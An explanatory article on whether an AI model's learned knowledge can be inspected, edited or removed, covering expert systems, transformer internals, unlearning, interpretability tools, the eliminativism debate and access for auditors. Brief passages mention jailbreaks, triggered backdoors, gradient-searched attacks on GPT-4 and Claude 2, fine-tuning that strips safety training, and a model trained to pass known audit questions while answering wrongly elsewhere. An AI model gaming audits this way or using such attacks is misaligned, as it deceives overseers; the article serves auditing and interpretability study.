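# Whether an AI system's learned knowledge can be inspected and corrected from its internal state, or only through inputs and outputs

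## Inspecting, changing and removing what a system has learned

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and training on text enables them to answer questions about capital cities, chemical formulas or drug doses. Some of the answers are wrong or out of date, and others draw on information that a developer or a court wants removed.

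Researchers disagree about whether and how a single piece of information that a network has learned can be inspected or changed. Some try to find it inside the network and inspect or change it there. Others only test the network's answers and train it further when the answers are bad. Still others doubt that a network contains separate pieces of knowledge at all.

### Knowledge in the form of rules

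The problem hardly arose for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which drew conclusions from if-then rules that specialists had supplied. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used such rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Randall Davis built a companion program, TEIRESIAS, that let a physician who could not program trace and repair mistakes in MYCIN's rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN had attributed a patient's blood infection to two organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected the second and named two others that were missing.

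TEIRESIAS then displayed the rule behind the wrong answer, Rule 184, with the question "Is this rule correct?" The rule gave weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* whenever an organism had a certain shape, stain and oxygen tolerance and its broader category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but replied that one of its conditions should have failed, because MYCIN should have worked out the category. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that might have supplied the category. Both were sound, but neither applied to the patient, so a rule had to be missing. Davis had deleted one to create the fault. The expert typed in a replacement, Rule 383, and TEIRESIAS reran the case. The wrong organism disappeared from the list and the two missing ones appeared. If Rule 184 had been wrong, the expert would have answered no and corrected it immediately.

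People could also inspect the drug doses stored in MYCIN, so they could have traced a wrong dose to a wrong number. A physician could type "How did you calculate the dose for gentamicin?", and the program printed its stored figure for meningitis, 1.7 milligrams per kilogram every eight hours for patients over two years old. It also printed the formula that lowered the dose for patients with weak kidneys. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (Bennett and Scott, 1980) shows this exchange, along with a rule that includes its author's name and a reference to the medical literature.

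Davis stated two assumptions that made this possible. The first was that one can separate a program's knowledge from the machinery that reasons with it. MYCIN, for example, kept its rules in a knowledge base, separate from the "inference engine" that applied them. The second was that an expert can understand the form in which the program stores its knowledge. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a neural network, because the same weights both store information and process it, and nobody arranged them so that a person could understand them.

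### How a language model computes an answer

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The program running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

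Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the steps in between. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, which it takes from a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. Both add their result to the vector that is already there:

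h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward part. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into the output probabilities, which are positive and sum to one.

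The weights are the numbers in the model's tables and matrices, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the vectors and other intermediate numbers that the model computes afresh for each input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, an open model with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. For each token, the running vector therefore produces 131,072 numbers across the layers, not counting those inside the attention and feed-forward parts.

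If a fact about gentamicin has a specific location, the feed-forward parts are a natural place to look. One can treat each of their units, or neurons, as an entry in a lookup memory. One set of weights responds to a pattern in the incoming vector, and another determines what the neuron adds to the vector when that pattern appears. But Ferrando and colleagues also report that most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input, and that a network can spread one property across many neurons. Nobody can therefore understand a neuron just by reading its weights, the way Davis's expert could understand Rule 184 by reading it.

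Training explains why. At the start the weights are random. The model processes a passage from its training text and assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss, a measure of the error, is −log p: close to zero when p is close to one, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

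new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight)

This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it over a huge amount of text. A sentence about gentamicin changes a great many weights very slightly, and later sentences about football and tax law change the same weights again. The program does not record how much each sentence contributed to a weight's final value.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on medical dialogues or on examples of polite refusals.

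### Levels of access

Few people outside the company that trained a commercial model can see all of this. At the least, an outsider can send inputs and see text outputs, which is called query access or, in most papers, "black-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum for an informative audit.

A tester who can see output probabilities can learn a good deal more than one who sees only text. In a single answer, a model that gives the right dose with probability 0.55 and a wrong one with probability 0.40 may look the same as one that is right with probability 0.99. A tester with text alone would have to ask many times to see the difference. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that with enough of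 these probabilities an outsider can also work out architectural details the developer didn't intend to reveal, such as the length of the model's vectors.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the company uses them to update the model's weights on its own machines, and the customer can then query the changed model without seeing the weights.

Access to activations lets a researcher record what the network computes as it processes an input. A researcher with access to the weights can compute any activation or gradient, change the network and, unless the access arrangement prevents it, copy the network. A developer can keep the weights private and still offer some of this access through an interface that runs outside researchers' analyses on the developer's servers.

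Training data and records lie outside the model. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, access to them ranges from a list of topics that the developer excluded to controlled searches of the datasets. Someone who can search the data may find the page an error came from without examining the network's internals.

The usual labels for access blur these differences. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own examples as "grey-box" access and reserve "white-box" for fuller powers, such as free choice of the loss function. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as white-box access. An auditor who fine-tuned a model through an interface without looking inside it would therefore have white-box access under the second scheme but not the first.

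### Finding, changing and removing

Suppose that a language model, asked for the gentamicin dose for an adult with meningitis, gives 17 milligrams per kilogram every eight hours, ten times the figure in MYCIN's rules. Researchers often write a fact of this kind as a triple of subject, relation and object, as *The Tokens Remember* (2026) does. Here the subject is gentamicin, the relation is its dose for adult meningitis, and the object is the number. Inspecting what the model has learned, changing it and removing it are three different jobs.

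"Finding" a piece of knowledge in a model can mean establishing that the model has it or locating it among the weights, and people who argue about whether it is possible do not always mean the same one. A tester can do the first with queries alone. Suppose a model gives a drug's dose as 17 milligrams per kilogram when the correct figure is 1.7. The tester can ask for the dose in twenty different wordings, and if 17 appears under only one, the fault may lie in how that wording steers the answer. The tester can also ask for the total dose for a 70-kilogram patient. If the model answers 1,190 milligrams instead of 119, the error affects its calculations too. Output probabilities, if available, would show whether 1.7 was a close second. These tests don't show where in the network the figure comes from, but for many purposes that isn't necessary.

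Changing the knowledge means getting the model to give 1.7 from now on. An editing request adds a fourth item to the triple, the new object that replaces the old one. The change should also apply to paraphrases of the original question and to the 70-kilogram patient, but it should not affect the doses of other antibiotics. How far it should extend is partly a matter of choice. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France, and ask whether the model must also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

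Removal aims to produce a model that no longer has the information. The strictest definition is based on the training data. Yoon and colleagues hold that a procedure counts as "machine unlearning" only if its result is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the range of models the procedure might produce with the range retraining might produce.

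If F is a single faulty web page, a model retrained without it may well still answer the question about the dose, perhaps correctly, from other pages. Under this definition, a model that refuses to discuss gentamicin would then be further from true unlearning than one that gives a dose. The definition also fits some requests badly. Nobody can easily list the documents from which a model learned dangerous chemistry, and a developer who wants to remove that ability cares little which documents they were. Much of the literature therefore uses "unlearning" more loosely, to mean altering a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge or abilities.

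Researchers have applied that looser heading to several different kinds of methods. Some lower the probability of certain answers. Others scramble the activations that a topic produces, train the model to reply that it does not know, or put a filter around the model without changing its weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the weights, from suppression, which acts on the model's outputs. Suppression is popular because removal is difficult in practice. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, true removal often means modifying every weight, which takes a lot of computation and may damage the model's other abilities, and even then complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

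*Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of image classifiers, argues that testing outputs alone cannot verify whether information has been removed from a model or is still there but blocked from reaching the output.

Editing falls between changing and removing. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe editing methods as redirecting an input to a new target without necessarily removing the old information. This may not matter much for the dose, since a hospital needs the model to give 1.7 reliably, and a trace of 17 in the weights is harmless as long as nothing brings it back. With a private address or instructions for making a pathogen, the problem is that any trace remains. Removing the figure 17, even perfectly, would not make the model give 1.7 unless it had learned that figure from somewhere else.

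### Reading internals and writing to them

Reading a model's internals and writing to them are different activities, and a person can do either without the other. This distinction applies across all three tasks. Reading means drawing conclusions from the model's weights or activations about what it represents, and writing means altering those weights or activations.

The simplest tool for inspecting a model's internal state is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. To build a sentiment probe, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer, trains the classifier on part of them and checks its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations carry information about sentiment, but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that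 information to produce its output. A powerful enough probe may also have learned the task itself, so some researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on randomised labels.

A probe can find only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. If z is the activation vector, the autoencoder computes feature strengths s and from them a reconstruction z′. Training minimises

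‖z − z′‖² + α‖s‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets how strongly it does so. There are more features than numbers in z, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that the reconstruction misses between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in z.

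Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A researcher chooses a direction in activation space, perhaps one that a probe has found, and adds or subtracts a multiple of it. Subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction, for example, has made models produce negative text. The weights do not change, so the effect ends when the intervention does.

Located knowledge editing combines the two. *The Tokens Remember* describes the usual first stage as experimenting on the activations to identify the feed-forward layers and token positions that seem responsible for a fact. The second stage changes the weights in those layers.

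| Method | Reads internals? | Writes to internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, the weights |
| Probe | Yes, activations | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, activations | No |
| Steering | Usually, to find a direction | Yes, activations, while the model runs |
| Located knowledge editing | Yes | Yes, the weights |

Fine-tuning by gradient descent uses a model's activations and weights to calculate changes to the weights, but no person or tool identifies which layer holds the dose of gentamicin. Changing the prompt also changes the activations, as any change of input does, but the person who writes the prompt neither inspects nor directly sets them. Pasting the correct dosing table into the prompt may fix the answer for that conversation, but the next user, without the table, may get the wrong answer of 17 again.

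The claim that correcting a model "requires internal access" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that something has to change the weights, which is true of any correction meant to last without a prompt or a filter. This settles very little, because a hospital can change weights it never sees by uploading corrected dosing sheets to a fine-tuning service. It can also mean that someone has to understand where the model stores the dose, or in what form. That is a much stronger claim, and the hospital's success or failure would be evidence about it. The opposite claim, that inputs and outputs are enough, is also ambiguous. It may describe a tester who only asks questions, or a developer who asks questions and then retrains the whole network based on the answers.

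## The view that separate pieces of knowledge do not exist inside a network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some neural networks have no part or state that is their knowledge of a particular fact. Anyone who looks for a drug dose inside a language model assumes that the model does have such a part or state. Connectionism is the programme of modelling thought with artificial neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. The paper argues that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon offered no evidence that human memory does work that way, and thought it too early to tell.

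The conclusion is more radical than the claim that folk psychology makes mistakes. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, does not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs might go the way of phlogiston. Their argument has four premises:

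1. Beliefs are entities that an everyday theory of the mind posits, and a better theory may replace it.
2. The everyday theory treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning and its own effects.
3. Networks of a certain kind contain no such states.
4. If a successful new theory contains nothing that an old theory's entities could plausibly be, those entities do not exist.

They admitted that applying the fourth premise is a matter of judgement, since nobody has a measure of how different two kinds of entity must be. The second and third premises matter most to whether a network's knowledge can be inspected and corrected.

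### Propositional modularity

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the keys are in the refrigerator". Believing it, wanting it and fearing it are different propositional attitudes. Ramsey and colleagues used the term "propositional modularity" for the assumption that such attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and behaviour.

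"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. "Semantically interpretable" means that each state is about something and has its typical causes and effects because of what it is about. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.

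The causal part of the definition is the most demanding. Suppose, for example, that Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have drawn this conclusion from either belief or from both. People ordinarily assume that one of these explanations is correct, and that one of the two beliefs may have played no part.

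If a language model stored each piece of knowledge separately, it could lose the dose of gentamicin and nothing else, and the stored dose would either have contributed to a particular answer or not. Even for people, losing exactly one belief has to be understood somewhat loosely. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he also no longer believes that he has unplugged something. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France raises the same difficulty.

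Most computer models of memory before connectionism fitted propositional modularity easily. In a semantic network, a kind of diagram psychologists used in the 1970s, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts in it. Deleting the node removes that proposition and leaves the others alone. Someone could also delete one of MYCIN's rules without changing the others, but could not always tell from that rule alone what the deletion would do. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* argues that when rules carry degrees of certainty, as MYCIN's did, treating each as meaningful on its own requires strong assumptions about independence that practical applications rarely satisfy.

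### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show what a memory without propositional modularity would look like. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units, and one output unit. Each proposition enters as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "dogs have paws" is 11000011 00110011. An output near 1 means true, and one near 0 means false.

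They trained the network on sixteen propositions until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true ones and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones, such as "fish have fleas". If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connection weights and 5 biases, which are also trained numbers and are added to the totals in the hidden and output units. The trained network also gave the right answers for two propositions outside the sixteen, "cats have legs" and "cats have scales".

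Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, in the sense that it classifies the sentence correctly. But no unit or weight represents that proposition. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them contributes to many answers. In a semantic network, one can ask whether the node for "dogs have fur" was active during a search. Ramsey and colleagues held that the corresponding question about Network A makes no sense.

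They then trained Network B in the same way with one more proposition, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. They could have trained more networks, with a few propositions more or fewer, that would all classify "dogs have fur" as true. In their view, these networks would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, except that they gave the right answer. In folk psychology, by contrast, everyone who believes that dogs have fur shares a psychological state from which one can predict other things.

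The argument applies only to networks that store information in this widely distributed way and whose hidden units have no obvious meaning. In a network with one unit for "dog" and another for "fur", the connection between them could count as the proposition that dogs have fur. The network must also be meant as an alternative to symbolic accounts of memory. If it only described the hardware that runs a symbolic memory, the separate beliefs would still exist in that memory.

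Connectionists already knew that this can make errors hard to locate. Smolensky (1988) wrote in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that when a network gets something wrong about the world, "it is not necessarily possible to localize a failure of veridical representation". Ramsey and colleagues quoted him and added that this can be a real inconvenience to the network's builder. A physician using TEIRESIAS could trace MYCIN's wrong answer to a missing rule, but if Network A had classified "dogs have fur" as false, there would have been no single faulty entry to find.

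The widespread differences between Networks A and B leave open whether someone could deliberately alter Network A so that it accepted "fish have eggs" and kept its other sixteen answers. The two networks came from separate training runs, and training can change every weight as long as the answers come out right.

### Objections to the argument

Some critics thought Network A was too small and limited to show anything about human memory. They doubted that such networks could handle thousands of propositions, and they pointed out that a person can tell Henry where the keys are without retraining him on everything else he knows. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their claim was conditional, so nothing follows about human beliefs if networks like theirs turn out to be bad models of human memory. This reply doesn't help with an artificial system that is known to be a network, where the only question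 is how it stores what it has learned.

Other critics suggested that the network might store its propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, which makes the sentence very hard to locate in the raw contents, but a person who knew the storage scheme could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a scheme in Network A, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely.

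One candidate for a separate belief inside a network was the pattern of activations. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 on the paper's scale, and each proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last much longer than activations do. A person may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until today, but the network has the pattern only while it processes that input, and it can have only one pattern at a time.

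The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed something close to a repair, which treats the belief as the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern when it receives the proposition. A sugar cube is likewise soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last but denied that they are separate. Clouseau's belief about the train can influence what he does while his belief about the hotel plays no part. In Network A, the same weights underlie every disposition, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that some had contributed to an answer and others had not.

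Egan objected that a representation spread over many weights may still be a separate cause, and she found no argument in the 1990 paper that it cannot. She compared it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which is a single cause in molecular genetics even though the chemical structure that makes it up may be an arbitrary collection in biochemical terms. She also denied that folk psychology assumes anything about how the brain stores beliefs. Six-year-olds explain people's behaviour by what they believe, and there is no evidence that they have views about storage. On her account, folk psychology would be false of a robot whose every movement Martian scientists controlled remotely, but not of a person whose memory was a distributed network.

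If Egan is right, a language model can have a wrong belief about gentamicin even though no particular set of weights is that belief. This is more useful to a philosopher than to an engineer, who still has to know which changes to the weights would alter only that belief. Egan accepts that it may not be obvious how to do this in a distributed network.

Andy Clark tried to pick out the active belief without looking for a separate state. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. In reply, Stich (1991) returned to the Clouseau example in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Suppose the inspector reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that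 the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train as the cause. The same problem affects anyone who deletes a suspected fact from a model to see whether an answer depended on it, because the model may reach the same answer another way.

In the same paper Stich withdrew part of the 1990 argument. William Lycan had held that the word "belief" could refer to some inner state that a mature psychology will identify, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. In 1990 Stich and his colleagues rejected this, arguing that phlogiston would then exist too, as oxygen. Stich now called that reply a mistake. He had come to think that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, and that the claim "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false. This change affects the argument's fourth premise but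 not its claims about storage in networks.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenged that claim. They took the argument to assume that if two representations share the same units and connections, then whenever one is causally active, the other must be active too. They offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple, distributed network in which one representation can be added or deleted. Forster and Saidel concluded that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories. A defender of the 1990 argument can still ask whether whatever is separate in such a network is also truly distributed.

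### A memory with two weights

Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, separates two properties that the debate had tended to merge. Storage is distributed when one item is spread over many weights, and superpositional when many items share the same weights. If a network stored the dose of gentamicin across a thousand weights that did nothing else, an engineer could reset those weights without affecting anything else. Any difficulty in correcting a single item therefore comes from the sharing. But shared weights do not always prevent an engineer from changing one item without disturbing the others, as a very small example shows.

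Take a memory with two weights. Each question reaches it as a pair of numbers, the question's key. The memory multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in the key and adds the two results. An answer of 1 means true and −1 means false. The key for "dogs have fur" is (0.6, 0.8), the key for "dogs have paws" is (0.8, −0.6), and the weights are (−0.2, 1.4). The answers are then:

fur: (−0.2 × 0.6) + (1.4 × 0.8) = 1

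paws: (−0.2 × 0.8) + (1.4 × −0.6) = −1

The answer about paws is wrong. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight is the mistake. Adding twice the paws key to the weights nevertheless corrects it:

(−0.2, 1.4) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.4, 0.2)

| Change | Weights | Answer on fur | Answer on paws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | −1 |
| Add the paws key twice | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
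| Add the paws key once | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| Change only the first weight | (2.3, 1.4) | 2.5 | 1 |

Adding the key twice changes both weights but only one answer, the one about paws. Adding it once erases that answer without replacing it. Changing a single weight could also correct the answer about paws, but would spoil the one about fur.

The edit works because the two keys are at right angles, which means that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives zero: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × −0.6) = 0. Adding any amount of the paws key to the weights therefore does not change the answer about fur. The original weights were the fur key minus the paws key, so each answer had its own record in the memory, stored as a direction that involved both weights. The paws record contributes exactly zero to the answer about fur, so in this case it makes sense to ask which stored record produced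 the answer.

This is the kind of hidden scheme that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would damage their argument. They could answer that the memory is not really distributed, because redrawing the axes along the two keys gives one number for each answer. But then shared weights alone would not show that a network's storage is distributed in the sense they need, and shared weights were their main evidence about Network A.

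The example assumes that the editor knows the keys and that the keys do not overlap. Two weights allow only two keys at right angles, and a third would overlap with at least one of them. Network A's inputs overlap heavily. "Dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units, and they share six. Network A also has a hidden layer, which makes the effect of a change harder to calculate. Methods for rewriting single facts in language models, such as ROME, have to deal with overlapping keys. The two-weight memory shows only that one piece of knowledge can sometimes be changed even when the knowledge is spread over shared weights. Whether a clean edit exists in a particular network has to be tested by experiment.

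### Chalmers on thought logging

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) turns the old dispute into a research task by proposing that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. He argues that finding the concepts active in a system is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude also matters, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

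His long-term aim is a "thought logging" system. It would produce a running list of an AI system's attitudes from the computational facts about the system, including its weights and activations, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

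A complete log would be endless, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, logging only the most significant ones, or letting people search for those that meet some criterion. He places active judgements in a network's activations and standing beliefs in its weights. A log of active judgements would therefore include the wrong dose of gentamicin only when a conversation had brought it up. An inspector who wanted to find the error in advance would need a searchable log.

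Chalmers describes two extensions relevant to correction. "Reason logging" would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, as Clouseau's case requires. "Mechanism logging" would add the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude, so that an engineer would know where to intervene. He expects the programme to take decades.

Any such log needs a theory of what makes an internal state a particular belief. Chalmers sorts the existing theories by two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so a unit that reliably responds to cats represents cats. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on what the system does with it, so a state represents cats if strengthening it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas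 such as democracy. The use principle handles abstract ideas better but often leaves the content undecided. Chalmers therefore expects a satisfactory theory to draw on both, and says nobody has a complete one yet.

He does not require beliefs to be separate parts of the machinery. In reply to the 1990 argument, he holds that a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes even if it is not designed around them, and that the same may be true of people. He is also willing to replace "belief" with a broader notion that covers any state representing the world as being some way. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature without having a mind. When a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, he suggests that it may have no stable belief, only different judgements on different occasions. If so, a wrong dose that appeared under only one wording would not be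 a belief that anyone could find and correct.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tests language models against four criteria for belief. The models' activations strongly tracked whether statements were true, which fits the information criterion. Steering along the directions that probes had found reliably changed what the models did, which fits the use criterion. With training on varied data, the same directions also worked consistently across subjects. The models did only moderately well on coherence, the requirement that a system's beliefs fit together, though a log of a person's beliefs might not be much more coherent.

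Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. An older worry, which goes back to W. V. Quine, is that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the facts about a system equally well. If so, no single log of the system's beliefs and desires would be the correct one, however much of the network a researcher could see.

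Chalmers finds each of the methods available when he wrote incomplete. Causal tracing disrupts a model's activations, then restores them piece by piece to see which ones bring back a particular answer. It handles one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and its results depend on wording. After a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it could advise a visitor to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when a prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower.

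Probes can decode whole propositions. In a network trained on the board game Othello, they recovered which squares held black or white tiles, and when researchers altered the corresponding activations, the network's moves fit the altered board. But each probe needs examples whose truth is already known, and each proposition ordinarily needs its own probe. Some researchers have begun to reduce the need for new probes by decoding a name and a country separately, then testing whether the model has bound them together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". This method still covers only the kinds of proposition they designed it for, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

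Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of propositions in advance. The largest one Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and about a hundred were active at a time. A running list of active features would be a step towards a log, but most interpretable features correspond to concepts rather than propositions. The list might contain "gentamicin" and "1.7" without showing whether the model took the number to be the dose or a mistake in the user's question.

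A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, but it may leave out what mattered or misstate why the model answered as it did. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic announced in 2026, after Chalmers's survey, instead produce descriptions in ordinary language from the model's activations. These descriptions are closer in form to a thought log, but the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) indicates that researchers already dispute whether they explain what a model does.

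## The view that internal access is necessary

Someone who doubts that a network contains separate beliefs can still think that its weights and activations reveal things its answers do not. Many outside auditors, who evaluate the risks of AI systems in a structured way, take this view for practical reasons. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, companies let outside auditors of their most advanced models do little more than send inputs, see outputs and read some documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that audits with such limited access cannot be rigorous.

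Some companies have argued that internal access is unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated.

### What auditors miss with queries alone

Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a language model accepts, so they choose inputs that seem relevant and miss failures that only unusual inputs cause. One such failure is a jailbreak, in which a prompt gets around the model's refusals, often through odd wording. Another is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

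The choice of inputs can also mislead an auditor. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can make its results more misleading by training the model on the test cases. If an auditor always used the same twenty wordings to ask for the dose of gentamicin, the developer could train the model to answer 1.7 to those twenty and still answer 17 to any other wording.

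An auditor who can only send queries has to test the whole system at once. If a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a poison, the refusal may come from the model's weights or from a separate filter that blocks the answer. The auditor cannot tell which, and the difference matters to anyone who might later run the model without the filter.

Asking a language model to explain its answer does not reliably show how it produced that answer. When a physician asked MYCIN how it had calculated a dose, the program printed the figure and formula it had used. A language model instead generates more text, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations tend not to match the reasoning behind the answer. Other methods change parts of the input and track how the output changes, but they often fail to identify which parts caused the decision.

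Their last objection is that a failed query mainly suggests one remedy, training the model on the example it got wrong. This may correct the example without correcting the cause, and may introduce new faults. In several studies they cite, researchers almost completely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. These studies show that training on examples can leave the old behaviour easy to recover. Separate experiments would be needed to show that a repair aimed at a particular part of the network lasts longer.

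### What each further kind of access adds

A tester who has the weights can hold them fixed and calculate gradients for the input, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. The tester can then search for an input that causes a failure instead of waiting to come across one. The search works best on images, because a program can adjust each pixel by a small amount. Text is harder because a program can only replace one token with another, but researchers have found ways to approximate the search.

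Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches. The attackers did not have either model's weights, so they found the attacks on models with public weights and then tried them on the private ones. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence for the power of gradients, and it is, but it also shows that a tester can sometimes do without the internals of the model under test. Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They reply that the methods find different failures. Gradient searches often produce strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think of trying.

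A tester who can change activations can push the model's internal state towards a failure without searching for an input that causes one. If the model still behaves well, this gives some assurance about untested inputs. If it fails, the tester still has to check whether any real input would produce that internal state.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Queries only let the auditor compare the answers given to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. An auditor who can also record the model's activations can try to train a classifier to predict the user's politics from this internal state. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do this, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not treat the two groups differently.

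Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer tried to remove. Examining training data can reveal the source of a particular error, as well as other kinds of problems. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it | Does anyone have to interpret the internals? |
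|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Search for inputs that cause failures | No |
| Activations that the auditor can change | Push the model towards a failure without finding an input | No |
| Activations that the auditor can record | Test whether the model represents something | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Bring back abilities that normal use does not show | No |
| Training data and records | Trace a fault to its source | No |

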